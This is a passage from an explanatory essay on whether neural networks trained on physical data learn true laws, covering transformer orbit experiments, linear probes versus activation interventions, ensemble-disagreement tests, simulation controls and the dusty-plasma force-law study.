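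For a larger test, they fine-tuned the transformer on the strength of the force in about 10,000 systems. They then ran symbolic regression on its predictions, with the two masses m₁ and m₂ and the distance r as inputs. The correct answer is proportional to m₁m₂/r². They repeated the search on five random samples of 1,000 predictions and got five different formulas:

| Sample | Formula for the force |
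|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of the formulas don't contain r, so they imply that the force stays the same throughout an orbit. The same search recovered the correct law from the oracle's predictions all five times.

The search found a different formula for each of the five samples, but all five came from one fine-tuned transformer, which computes one function. Its predictions probably follow no short formula in m₁, m₂ and r, so the search fitted chance features of each sample. Vafa and colleagues read too much into the formulas when they conclude that the transformer extrapolates as if it had a different law for each sample.

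This test also requires information that the orbits barely contain. A planet's own mass hardly affects its path, so even someone who knew Newton's law could not calculate the force from the positions alone. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two forces from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data. The network could use these forces only if it retained something about each of 1,000 orbits, whereas the oracle received the masses as inputs.

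Two of their other results avoid the problem. In the test on our solar system, they scaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, which removes the planet's mass. For the transformer trained on bodies of similar mass, the positions determine both masses, because the bodies' distances from their common centre give the ratio of the masses, and the size and period of the orbit give the total mass. The search still returned a wrong law, m₁e^(−r).

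### What fine-tuning can show

Fine-tuning changes a network's weights, so these results describe the fine-tuned copies and only indirectly the original. Even if a copy had predicted forces well, the original might have contained nothing like a force, because a transformer can learn almost any function from enough examples. Vafa and colleagues reduce this risk by keeping the fine-tuning datasets small.

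Failure on this kind of test is also ambiguous, because a model may have learned a law without applying it. The researchers gave three leading language models of 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the positions of a planet at 450 moments and the strength of the force at ten of them, without saying that the ten values were forces. Most of the models' estimates for the other moments were poor, though all three could have stated Newton's law on request.

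The same paper has a similar result for the board game Othello. A transformer trained on lists of moves did no better on the probe than one with no training on games. But after both were trained to identify which player had more pieces, the transformer trained on moves was right 96 per cent of the time and the other 75 per cent. The first transformer must have contained useful information about the board that the probe missed.

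So the probe measures how readily a network applies what it has learned to a new task. That is a reasonable measure if one hopes to use the network for new problems, but it is weak evidence about what the original network computes. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa also asks only whether such models have gone from prediction to understanding so far, and leaves open whether they could.

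### Positions as tokens

Liu and colleagues took up that open question, starting with the tokens. Before training, each of the 7,000 bins on an axis has its own embedding, a list of 768 random numbers. The embeddings of neighbouring bins are no more alike than those of distant ones, so the model has to learn the order of the bins during training.

Liu and colleagues measured how well it had done so by looking for a weighted sum of the 768 numbers that would give each bin's true coordinate. In Vafa and colleagues' trained network, the best sum for each axis had an R² of about 0.86. For coordinates spread evenly over 100 AU, that leaves a typical error of about 11 AU, more than the distance from the Sun to Saturn.

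Liu and colleagues call this a "deal breaker" because calculating a force requires accurate distances, but that is too strong. The network could not have predicted positions so well without accurate information about them, and its later layers can convert each embedding into a position even if the embeddings don't lie in order along a line. Liu and colleagues accept that the network could store its map of space in a nonlinear form. Positions stored that way would still make forces hard to learn from a few examples, which may be why the fine-tuned copies did so badly.

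In smaller experiments on simple waves, Liu and colleagues found that the share of variation the best sum missed followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 V^1.33 / D^1.15,

where V is the number of bins and D is the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. Using fewer bins is the cheaper remedy, but it makes the positions coarser.

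Giving the network coordinates as ordinary numbers can avoid the problem, but Vafa and colleagues had found that this predicted less well. Liu and colleagues traced the poor predictions to errors that accumulate in long forecasts, where each predicted position becomes an input to the next prediction. Small errors grew until the planet fell into its star or flew off to infinity. Adding random noise to the past positions during training fixed this, because the network learned to predict well from slightly wrong inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, ordinary numbers gave better forecasts than tokens at every dataset size. Without noise, they could do worse on large datasets, which fits Vafa and colleagues' result.

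A later study gives the diagnosis some support. Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, trained transformers of about the same size on 100,000 single-planet systems, again with 7,000 bins per axis. They fine-tuned the models on 25 forces per orbit and compared the directions of the predicted and true forces at 424 other moments. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and random directions would average 0. The plain transformer scored 0.337 over the eight planets of our solar system, each sampled at two rates.

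That score is strikingly low, because gravity always pulls the planet toward the star. Predicting the direction requires only the relative position of the two bodies, not a law of force. The failure therefore looks more like a problem with how the model represents space than with how it represents the laws of motion.

The best of the nine designs scored 0.544. It predicted the planet's movement relative to its star, and it was also trained to predict how its own activations (the values its neurons compute) would change from one moment to the next. For the Earth at the finer sampling rate, relative coordinates alone gave 0.56, and adding the extra training task raised this to 0.86. These force results come from one training run per design, so they are suggestive at best.

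Christou and colleagues also found that the design with the best force directions made less accurate forecasts than another design, which calculated each movement from the distances between the bodies and their relative motions. The second design had less than half the squared error of the first over 128 steps.

### Ellipses or forces

Better forecasts didn't turn Liu and colleagues' networks into Newtonian ones either. That depended on the context length, which is the number of past positions the network can use. Newton's law needs only two, because for a short time step Δt

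x(t + Δt) ≈ 2x(t) − x(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²,

where a is the acceleration. Liu and colleagues trained transformers with context lengths from 2 to 100 on simulated orbits of one planet around a star of fixed mass.

They then fitted linear probes, which are weighted sums of a network's activations chosen to match some quantity as closely as possible. Some probes targeted the strength of the force and its two components. Others targeted the geometry of the ellipse: half its length, half its width, and the two components of the Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector, which points towards the planet's closest approach and is longer for more elongated orbits. Liu and colleagues fitted each probe at many places in the network and reported the highest R²:

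| Context length | Force | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Context lengths in between gave intermediate results. Liu and colleagues conclude that the long-context network fits an ellipse to the past positions and continues along it, as Kepler might have done, while the short-context network calculates forces.

The long context includes the two most recent positions, which are all that Newton's method needs. The short context is usually enough for Kepler's method, because two positions a known time apart determine the ellipse when the star's mass is fixed. Since both networks have the information they need for either method, the difference must come from which calculation is easier to learn or gives better predictions at each context length.

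The long-context networks also predicted orbits more accurately. Liu and colleagues explain that an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to errors than a force calculated from two. A researcher who selected the network with the lowest prediction error would therefore have chosen one that fits ellipses rather than one that calculates forces.

Kepler's laws and Newton's law of gravitation are unusual among alternatives that fit the same data, because they also agree beyond it. For one planet and a fixed star, they predict the same future from every position and velocity that keeps the planet in orbit. They therefore imply the same vector field for these states, and recording more of these orbits could not reveal which of them a network uses.

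Newton's law and Kepler's laws give different predictions when the system changes. If a second heavy planet arrives, Newton's law adds its pull to the star's, while Kepler's laws don't account for it. Vafa and colleagues left out the pull of one planet on another, so on their 10 million solar systems, a network that used forces would predict orbits no better than one that used Kepler's laws.

In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, a commentary on the paper, Liu concludes that "world models are not unique" when a network has only one kind of task. Liu suggests training on more varied systems, including chaotic ones, whose trajectories don't follow a simple curve that the network could continue.

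Liu also writes that Vafa and colleagues' transformer had learned Kepler's laws, but the evidence is indirect. The ellipses appeared in new networks that received coordinates as numbers. In the original transformer, Liu and colleagues examined the embeddings, which can't show whether later layers fit ellipses.

In the version of the paper for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Liu and colleagues say that the preferences they built in "do not need to know that much about the underlying law". That is true of smoothness and robustness to noise, but less true of a context of two positions, which they chose because they already knew that Newton's law is a second-order equation. The short context is another way of building in second-order structure.

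### Whether the network uses the force

An R² of 0.999 shows that a weighted sum of the activations gives the force. It doesn't show that the network calculates the force and then uses it to predict the next position. Rearranging the equation for a short time step gives

a(t) ≈ [x(t + Δt) − 2x(t) + x(t − Δt)] / Δt².

So if the activations contain the two past positions and the predicted one, a linear probe can compute the force by subtraction, regardless of how the network made its prediction. For a circular orbit of radius 1 in Liu and colleagues' simulations, this formula is accurate to 0.3 per cent. But it probably doesn't fully explain the probe's success. Close to the star, where the force is greatest, the planet moves too far in one time step for the formula to hold, so a probe that relied on it would not reach 0.999.

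We can find out by changing the activations and seeing how the prediction changes. Ziming Liu had already worked on such a study of a simpler system, *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?* (Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark, 2024), which trained 25 small transformers on the motion of masses on frictionless springs. The law for each spring is a 2 × 2 matrix A, which multiplies the position and velocity to give their rates of change. Multiplying the position and velocity by another matrix, e^(AΔt), gives their exact values after a time Δt.

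The transformers could have worked from the law by combining AΔt with several past states, used powers of AΔt as in a Taylor series, or used the solution matrix e^(AΔt) directly. Linear probes gave evidence for all three methods. The best R² was 0.66 for AΔt, 0.67 for (AΔt)³ and 0.84 for e^(AΔt).

Kantamneni and colleagues then replaced a layer's activations with values reconstructed from just one of these quantities. With e^(AΔt), 18 of the 25 transformers still predicted better than guessing, compared with 11 with each of the other two, and the most successful replacements were better by a factor of about ten. They also made artificial activations from e^(AΔt) alone and could decode the other two quantities from these about as well as from the real ones.

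So AΔt, the law multiplied by the time step, could be decoded from the networks but was probably a by-product of the solution they used. The evidence was much weaker for springs with friction, and Kantamneni and colleagues are cautious about how far the result extends.

Sometimes a network makes no detectable use of a quantity that researchers can decode. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) describes a transformer trained on sequences of nested brackets. A probe estimated the nesting depth from the transformer's activations with a correlation of about 0.67, but removing this information did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task.

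In other cases the network does use what a probe finds. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) reports on a network trained on taxi routes. The researchers edited its activations to replace the taxi's current intersection with another, and in 93 per cent of 200 cases the network then chose the correct move from the new intersection. It chose that move in 8 per cent of cases when the edits were based on random intersections, and never without an edit. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) reports that similar edits in three video-generating models made balls roll right when they would otherwise have rolled left.

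These successes concern a position and a direction, which describe a system's state. A law relates such quantities, so showing that a network uses one requires further evidence. For Liu and colleagues' short-context network, one could increase the decoded force by a small amount δ at an early layer and check that the predicted position shifts by about δΔt², or 0.04δ with their time step. One could also double the decoded distance and check that the decoded force in later layers falls to a quarter of its original value. In the long-context network, changing the decoded ellipse should move the prediction onto the new ellipse, while changing the decoded force should have little effect.

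*Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) proposes a stricter standard for networks that carry a hidden state from step to step. A single edit to that state should produce the whole intended trajectory, and its effect should differ from the effects of random edits and edits aimed at other outcomes. Liu and colleagues used only linear probes. Their results show that context length changes which quantities are easiest to decode, but they do not yet show that either network calculates those quantities to predict orbits.

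## What is needed before a learned component counts as evidence

Showing that a transformer uses a force, rather than merely encoding it, requires experiments on its activations. A component that researchers build into a model doesn't need these experiments, because its output goes straight into the predicted rate of change. But the component alone shows very little about the true law. If a learned interaction curve levels off at high values, this shows only that at least one law with such an interaction fits the data and satisfies the model's assumptions. Another law whose interaction keeps rising might fit just as well under the same assumptions.

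To claim that the real interaction levels off, a researcher needs reasons to think that all the laws that fit the data level off too, and that the assumptions are true. Retraining the model, simulating rival laws, doing new experiments and making independent measurements can all provide such reasons, but none of them checks everything.

### Retraining the model

The easiest check is to retrain the model from different starting weights and on resampled data, and see whether the same component appears again. New starting weights may lead training to a different function that fits the same data. Resampling changes which errors are in the training data, so features that come from noise, such as the false ripples in Gonzalez's friction curves, tend to vary from run to run.

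Before comparing components, one has to remove differences of convention, such as a constant that can move between the self-term and the interaction, or a linear transformation of the messages.

Other differences change the explanation and should stay in the comparison. On the ring, suppose half the networks learn leak plus diffusion and half learn decay plus excitation. At xᵢ = 1 their self-terms are −1 and −3, which gives a variance of 1, but their total rates are identical, so comparing only predictions would show perfect agreement. If the same networks ran on a graph where one object had a third neighbour, the two groups' total rates for that object would differ by 1 at xᵢ = 1, with a variance of 0.25.

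### The d-statistic

Vasiliauskaite and Antulov-Fantulin turn disagreement between retrained networks into a significance test. They train each network on its own bootstrap sample, which is a random selection from the original data that can include the same measurement more than once. For an object i in state xᵢ, the d-statistic is the variance of the predicted rates of change,

d(xᵢ) = Varₘ[Ψₘ(xᵢ)],

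where Ψₘ is the prediction of network m. By calculating d for training inputs with random subsets of the networks, they find the distribution f_d of values to expect where there are data. If a new input gives the value d*, its p-value is

p = ∫ f_d(ξ) dξ, from ξ = d* to infinity.

Here, p is the probability of at least as much disagreement on the training data. The prediction counts as unreliable when p is 0.05 or less. The inductive bias probe also compares retrained copies of a network, but those copies learn new tasks, while the networks here all learn the same task.

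One experiment used 50 networks trained on five trajectories for each of five simulated systems. As the starting states moved further from the training range, both the forecast errors and the share of rejected predictions grew.

They also tried the test on the nervous system of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, whose wiring biologists have mapped. They used the real map of 279 neurons but simulated the activity with the FitzHugh–Nagumo equations, which use two variables to describe how a neuron fires and recovers. They trained 20 networks on one simulated trajectory, estimated the rates of change from successive states, and made forecasts from a new starting state.

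For one neuron, the forecast followed the true activity throughout, and the test accepted most of the predictions. For another, the forecast was reasonably accurate for about 1,000 time steps, roughly one cycle, and then drifted away, and the test rejected most of the predictions. So the test distinguished a good forecast from a bad one without using the true activity, as someone with real recordings would need to do.

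It was not a test of the components, however, because d compares total rates of change. The worm simulation shows why this matters. Its equations divide the input to neuron i by the number of its incoming links, kᵢ, so with a coupling strength c the interaction can be written in two ways:

−(c/kᵢ) Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ(xⱼ − xᵢ) = cxᵢ − (c/kᵢ) Σⱼ Aᵢⱼxⱼ.

The term cxᵢ can belong to the interaction or to the neuron itself. After the division, the links into every neuron add up to 1, so differences in the number of neighbours no longer determine where the term belongs. If a model scales the links in the same way, 20 trained copies could all make the same forecasts but give different predictions of how a neuron would behave alone.

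### Why agreement can mislead

Even for total rates, agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement. If F is the true rate and Ψ̄ is the average prediction, then

average of (Ψₘ − F)² = d + (Ψ̄ − F)².

The d-statistic measures only the first term on the right. A large d therefore guarantees a large average error, but the error can still be large when d is small. Vasiliauskaite and Antulov-Fantulin warn that a set of networks "could be very certain about a very wrong prediction".

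Networks can share an error because they share an assumption. For example, a Hamiltonian network trained on a damped oscillator won't contain friction, no matter how many times the training is repeated. Networks can also share a gap in the data. Every bootstrap sample of a recording on the unit circle lies on the unit circle, so resampling can't reveal what happens elsewhere. The networks may still agree off the circle, because they are all biased toward slowly varying functions.

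The test can also raise false alarms. On a new graph of 15 objects, it gave low confidence to accurate-looking forecasts for the protein and population models. This can happen because the threshold depends on how much the networks' predictions differ on the training data. If the predictions are nearly identical there, a slightly larger spread elsewhere can count as significant even though the error is too small to matter.

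Repeated training runs are more informative if they differ in more than their starting weights. One could also change the activation function, the inputs or the penalty on complexity, or replace a Hamiltonian network with one that has only second-order structure. A feature of the learned component that survives all these changes is less likely to be a product of any one modeling choice.

### Simulating rival laws

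Another way to assess the evidence for an extracted law is to run the whole procedure on data from a different law. The researcher simulates a plausible rival law with the same number of objects, the same sampling times and the same noise as the real data. Training, inspection and formula search then have to follow the same steps as they did on the real data, including any choices about which runs to keep.

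Suppose a procedure returns an inverse-square law in 95 per cent of simulations where that law is true, but also in 60 per cent of simulations of a rival. Finding an inverse-square law in the real data would multiply the odds in its favour by only 95/60, or about 1.6. If the rival's rate were 1 per cent, the odds would rise by a factor of 95.

Such a control can show that a dataset is too small or too uniform before anyone interprets the result. Take the choice between gravity and a spring-like attraction, based on one planet's orbit. Let D be the root-mean-square difference between the accelerations that the two laws predict, and let σ be the standard deviation of independent, normally distributed errors. A procedure that picks whichever law fits N measurements better will be wrong with probability

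Φ(−√N D/2σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. With errors of 10 per cent, ten measurements of an orbit like the Earth's would give the wrong law about 29 per cent of the time. For an orbit like that of Mars, the figure is below 0.1 per cent. A network followed by a formula search will usually do worse than this ideal procedure, and simulation is the practical way to find out how much worse.

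Testing a method on several simulated laws partly shows whether it can tell different laws apart. Cranmer and colleagues' method returned different formulas for different forces, so its output depended on the force being simulated. But success on springs and charges in one set of simulations doesn't show that the method could distinguish the serious rival laws in another dataset, with its own gaps and noise.

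The control also tests only the rival laws that someone thinks to simulate. Simulating Mercury's orbit with other exponents in the law of gravity would not have led Hall to general relativity.

### Choosing an experiment that separates the candidates

When several candidates survive, the next step is to look for a situation in which their predictions differ. This could be a new starting state, a new graph or an intervention that changes part of the system. In 1965, William Hunter and Albey Reiner proposed the basic rule for two rival models, which is to run the experiment for which their predictions differ most.

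The four laws for the unit circle are a simple example. Each pair in the table gives dx/dt and dy/dt.

| Law | At (1, 0) | At (1.1, 0) | At (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frictionless oscillator | (0, −1) | (0, −1.1) | (0, −2) |
| Nearby states return to the circle | (0, −1) | (−0.23, −1.1) | (−6, −2) |
| Nearby states leave the circle | (0, −1) | (0.23, −1.1) | (6, −2) |
| Larger circles turn faster | (0, −1) | (0, −1.33) | (0, −8) |

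Suppose each measured rate has an error of standard deviation 0.5. No number of measurements at (1, 0) would help distinguish the four laws. At (1.1, 0), distinguishing the frictionless oscillator from any one of the others with a 5 per cent risk of error would take about 51 measurements. At (2, 0), a single measurement of both rates would be enough to identify the right law.

For learned models, the candidates could be networks from different runs and designs, along with formulas with nearly equal scores. One would simulate each feasible experiment with every candidate, then divide the variance of the predicted outcomes by that of the measurement error. The experiment with the highest ratio is usually the most informative. After running it, one can discard the candidates whose predictions failed and repeat the calculation. The d-statistic could supply the variance of the predictions, although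 Vasiliauskaite and Antulov-Fantulin use it only to flag unreliable ones.

Choosing an experiment still requires judgement. The networks' predictions often differ most at extreme states, where the experiment may be impossible or the answer unimportant. Random differences among the predictions can also hide a more interesting choice between two mechanisms. An outcome that none of the candidates predicted is still useful, because it suggests that they share a false assumption.

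If new experiments are impossible, researchers can hold back existing data from conditions where the candidate functions disagree, much as Cranmer and colleagues held back the densest dark-matter halos.

Candidates with the same vector field give the same trajectory from any given starting state, so separating them requires an intervention whose effect the researcher knows. A drug that halves the decay rate would separate the two versions of the self-stimulating protein, because one would settle at 3 and the other at 7. A drug that lowers the decay rate by a fixed 0.5 would not, because both would settle at 3. A biologist who didn't know which kind of drug it was could easily draw the wrong conclusion from a result of 3.

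### Learning the forces between dust particles

The remaining check is to calculate a quantity that the learned component implies and compare it with an independent measurement. Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues at Emory University did this in *Physics-tailored machine learning reveals unexpected physics in dusty plasmas* (2023). They used real recordings from an experiment on dusty plasma, which is ionised gas containing small charged particles. Nobody fully knew the force law of this system.

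The experiment used plastic spheres about a hundredth of a millimetre wide, suspended in argon gas above an electrode. Each sphere carried a negative charge of about 10,000 electrons. Ions streaming down past a sphere gather below it in a wake, which attracts other spheres. The wake of an upper sphere can pull on a lower one without an equal pull in return, so the forces between two spheres need not be equal and opposite.

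A scanning laser sheet and a high-speed camera recorded the particles' positions in three dimensions 200 times a second. The five experiments had between 9 and 18 particles, and the recording of 15 particles lasted 49 seconds. Smaller groups tended to settle into rotating crystals. Such data would contain little information about how the force depends on distance, because the distances between particles barely change, as in a circular orbit. A magnet under the particles helped keep the larger groups moving.

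The researchers modelled only the horizontal motion. If rᵢ is the horizontal position of particle i, its acceleration is

r̈ᵢ = Σⱼ fᵢⱼ r̂ᵢⱼ + fᵢ(env) − γᵢṙᵢ,

where fᵢⱼ is the force from particle j divided by the mass of particle i, and r̂ᵢⱼ is the direction from j to i. The other terms are the force from the surroundings, also divided by mass, and the drag from the gas. Three small networks supply the unknown functions:

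| Network | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Horizontal distance, both heights, both size labels | Strength of fᵢⱼ |
| Surroundings | The particle's position and size label | Two components of force |
| Drag | The particle's size label | γᵢ |

The size label is the particle's average height, since heavier particles float lower. The researchers avoided calculating accelerations from noisy positions by multiplying both sides of the equation by a smooth function of time and integrating over a short window. This moves the derivatives onto the smooth function, which they can differentiate exactly. They report that they needed this method to get good results.

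On parts of the recordings not used in training, the R² for acceleration was between 0.991 and 0.996, which corresponds to a typical error of 6 to 9 per cent. Yu and colleagues point out that R² tests only the sum of the three terms. They gave the networks different inputs to separate the terms, and argue that the networks could not be distinguished otherwise.

Different inputs are necessary but not always sufficient. Suppose every pair of N particles repelled each other with a strength k times their distance. The total on particle i would be

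Σⱼ k(rᵢ − rⱼ) = Nk(rᵢ − R),

where R is the average position of all the particles. If R stayed fixed, this would depend only on where particle i was, so the network for the surroundings could represent it equally well. A large error of this kind is unlikely here, because it would add a part to the interaction that grows with distance, and the learned repulsion falls off.

Drag could also be confused with a force from the surroundings. In a steadily rotating crystal, each particle's position determines its velocity, so a force that depends on position could replace drag in the fit. Irregular motion makes the two easier to tell apart, but R² alone can't show whether the recorded motion was irregular enough to do so.

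The learned forces agreed with what physicists expected from the wakes. For two nearly identical particles at different heights, the force on the upper one was about twice that on the lower one at the shortest distance. At a larger height difference, the lower particle was attracted to the upper one. The model's structure did not require either result.

Theory predicts that two particles at the same height exert equal and opposite forces on each other. The model gave this result for two particles of nearly equal size, but that is weak evidence, because swapping them hardly changes the network's inputs. A better test used two particles of different sizes. Their accelerations differed by a constant factor of 2.6 as the distance between them changed, as they should if the forces are equal and one particle is 2.6 times as heavy.

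### Two estimates of each particle's mass

This comparison gives the ratio of two particles' masses, and repeating it for all pairs gives every mass up to a common scale. The motion can't determine the scale, because dividing all the masses by four and all the charges by two leaves every acceleration the same. Yu and colleagues therefore set the average mass of the largest particles to the manufacturer's value, 1.65 billionths of a gram.

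The second estimate comes from drag. For these spheres in argon, a law that Paul Epstein published in 1924 gives

γ = 12.2 P/d,

where P is the gas pressure in pascals, d is the diameter in micrometres and γ is in units of one per second. The learned γ therefore gives the diameter, and the known density of the plastic then gives the mass. The two estimates agreed closely across all five experiments. This is a demanding test, because the mass depends on the cube of the diameter. An error of 10 per cent in the drag would change the mass by roughly 30 per cent.

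The agreement between the two estimates is good evidence that the model separated drag from the other forces and got the relative strengths of the interactions right. If the model had attributed part of the drag to a force from the surroundings, the second estimate would probably have been wrong. But the two estimates are not completely independent, because they come from the same recordings and from networks that the researchers trained together, with the same size label as an input.

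Matching masses also can't confirm how the force depends on distance. If the learned forces between two particles were both wrong by the same factor at some distance, their ratio would still be right. Yu and colleagues argue that the correct masses also suggest correct charges, but this doesn't follow from the ratios, since multiplying every interaction by the same number would change the charges but not the ratios.

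### Charges that depart from the standard theory

The charges matter because they are the basis for the main claim to new physics. To estimate them, Yu and colleagues fitted a standard formula to the learned forces between particles at equal heights:

mᵢfᵢⱼ = (A/r)(1/r + 1/λ)e^(−r/λ).

Here r is the horizontal distance, A is proportional to the product of the two charges, and λ is the screening length, the distance over which the plasma weakens the force. In the usual theory, λ depends only on the plasma, and charge grows as the cube root of mass. In the experiments, λ was larger for larger particles and varied by almost a factor of three between pairs. Charge grew as mass to a power between 0.30 and 0.80. If one particle is eight times as heavy as another, it has twice the charge with a power of 1/3 and more than five times with a power of 0.80.

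To test these findings against the rival law, the researchers simulated 15 particles with wakes, a single screening length and charges that followed the cube-root rule, then ran the same procedure on the simulated data. The procedure recovered the charges and masses well, so it doesn't seem to produce a false exponent when the usual theory is true. This control supports the charge measurements much better than the agreement between masses does.

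In the same simulation, wakes made the fitted screening length, λ, 35 per cent shorter than the true one. When Yu and colleagues fitted the formula to the experimental forces, it also had visible systematic errors. They suggest that larger particles may have different wakes, which could make λ appear to depend on size. A simulation that varied the wakes with particle size but kept the true screening length the same for all particles would show whether this effect could account for a factor of three.

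The control is also limited because the simulation shares many of the model's assumptions. In both, forces act between pairs of particles, drag is proportional to velocity, and the surroundings exert a steady force. If a third particle changed the force between two others in the real plasma, the control could not show how that would affect the fitted charges. A simulation that broke these assumptions one at a time would be more informative.

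The reported error bars also miss some of the uncertainty. They are the standard deviations of results from ten models, each trained on nine-tenths of a recording. Any two models share eight-ninths of their training data, so their results tend to differ less than those of models trained on separate recordings. If the results differed only because of the choice of data, the jackknife, the usual correction for this overlap, would make the error bars about three times as long. Yu and colleagues note that the error bars also exclude any bias that the models share.

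The claim that the exponent rises with gas pressure is less secure than the claim that it differs from 1/3, because the five experiments used only three pressures, and the number of particles and the plasma conditions also varied. The team's result has already changed with more conditions, since an earlier conference abstract by Yu, Burton and colleagues, *Infer force laws in many-body dusty plasma systems*, reported a single exponent of 0.74 as a new scaling law. The cause of the variation is unknown. Collisions between ions and gas atoms are an obvious candidate, but Yu and colleagues would expect them to push the exponent below 1/3, and most of the departure from 1/3 is upwards.

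Emory University's *AI Reveals Unexpected New Physics in Dusty Plasma* (2025) presents the work as one of relatively few cases of AI discovering new physical laws. PNAS, the journal that published the study, gave it a Cozzarelli Prize, according to Emory University's *Emory scientists receive Cozzarelli Prize for discovery of new physics* (2026). The work deserves the attention, but the result is better described as a measurement than a law. The network measured forces between individual particles at a fixed height, which earlier methods could not do. Those measurements contradict a common theory but have not yet led to a formula that replaces it.

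### When several explanations pass every test

The dust model's components have fixed places in an equation, so it is clear which network represents drag. In an ordinary network, researchers have to find the parts as well as interpret them. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* tested whether the standard methods for this give a single answer, using networks small enough to check almost every possibility.

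Méloux and colleagues studied a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They first searched for circuits, which are parts of the network that give the right answers on their own, and found 85 that made no errors. They then tried to describe the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND and OR. They found an average of 536 consistent descriptions per circuit, which makes about 45,500 explanations of how the network computes XOR.

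They also worked in the other direction, starting with two possible algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that matched the algorithms' intermediate steps. Neurons counted as a match only if replacing their activity with their activity on another input changed the output exactly as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms had neurons that passed this intervention test perfectly, with 159 different matches in total.

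As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the one that started with algorithms. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, much as more varied data reduce the number of laws that fit. But Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the simplest or sparsest explanation was not enough to single one out.

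This makes it harder to use activation edits to show that a transformer calculates a force. A successful edit is better evidence than a linear probe, but a rival account of the same activations may pass the same test. The problem is probably less severe for physical quantities than for XOR. A label for a neuron in an XOR network has to fit only four input combinations, while a claim that some activations represent a force has to hold for thousands of distances and masses. Even so, Kantamneni and colleagues' spring networks contained evidence for three different methods at once.

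The result is less of a threat to components with their own inputs and outputs. A researcher needs to know which function such a component computes, and can find out by running it. Thousands of circuits might explain how the dust model's drag network turns a size label into a number, but they would all give the same drag.

Méloux and colleagues also consider the reply that an explanation need not be unique to be useful, as long as it lets people predict and control the network. They mention a dispute over a method for finding variables inside networks. Critics argued that the method's interventions could activate normally dormant pathways and so misrepresent the mechanism. Its defenders answered partly that it still allowed prediction and control. Méloux and colleagues also point out that two standard formulations of mechanics, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, describe the world in different terms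 and make the same predictions.

The reply is convincing when the alternatives agree on every prediction one needs. Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, for example, predict the same orbit for a satellite, so either can be used to plan a launch. The two versions of the self-stimulating protein model are also interchangeable for forecasting the protein's concentration, but not for choosing the dose of a drug that halves its decay rate.
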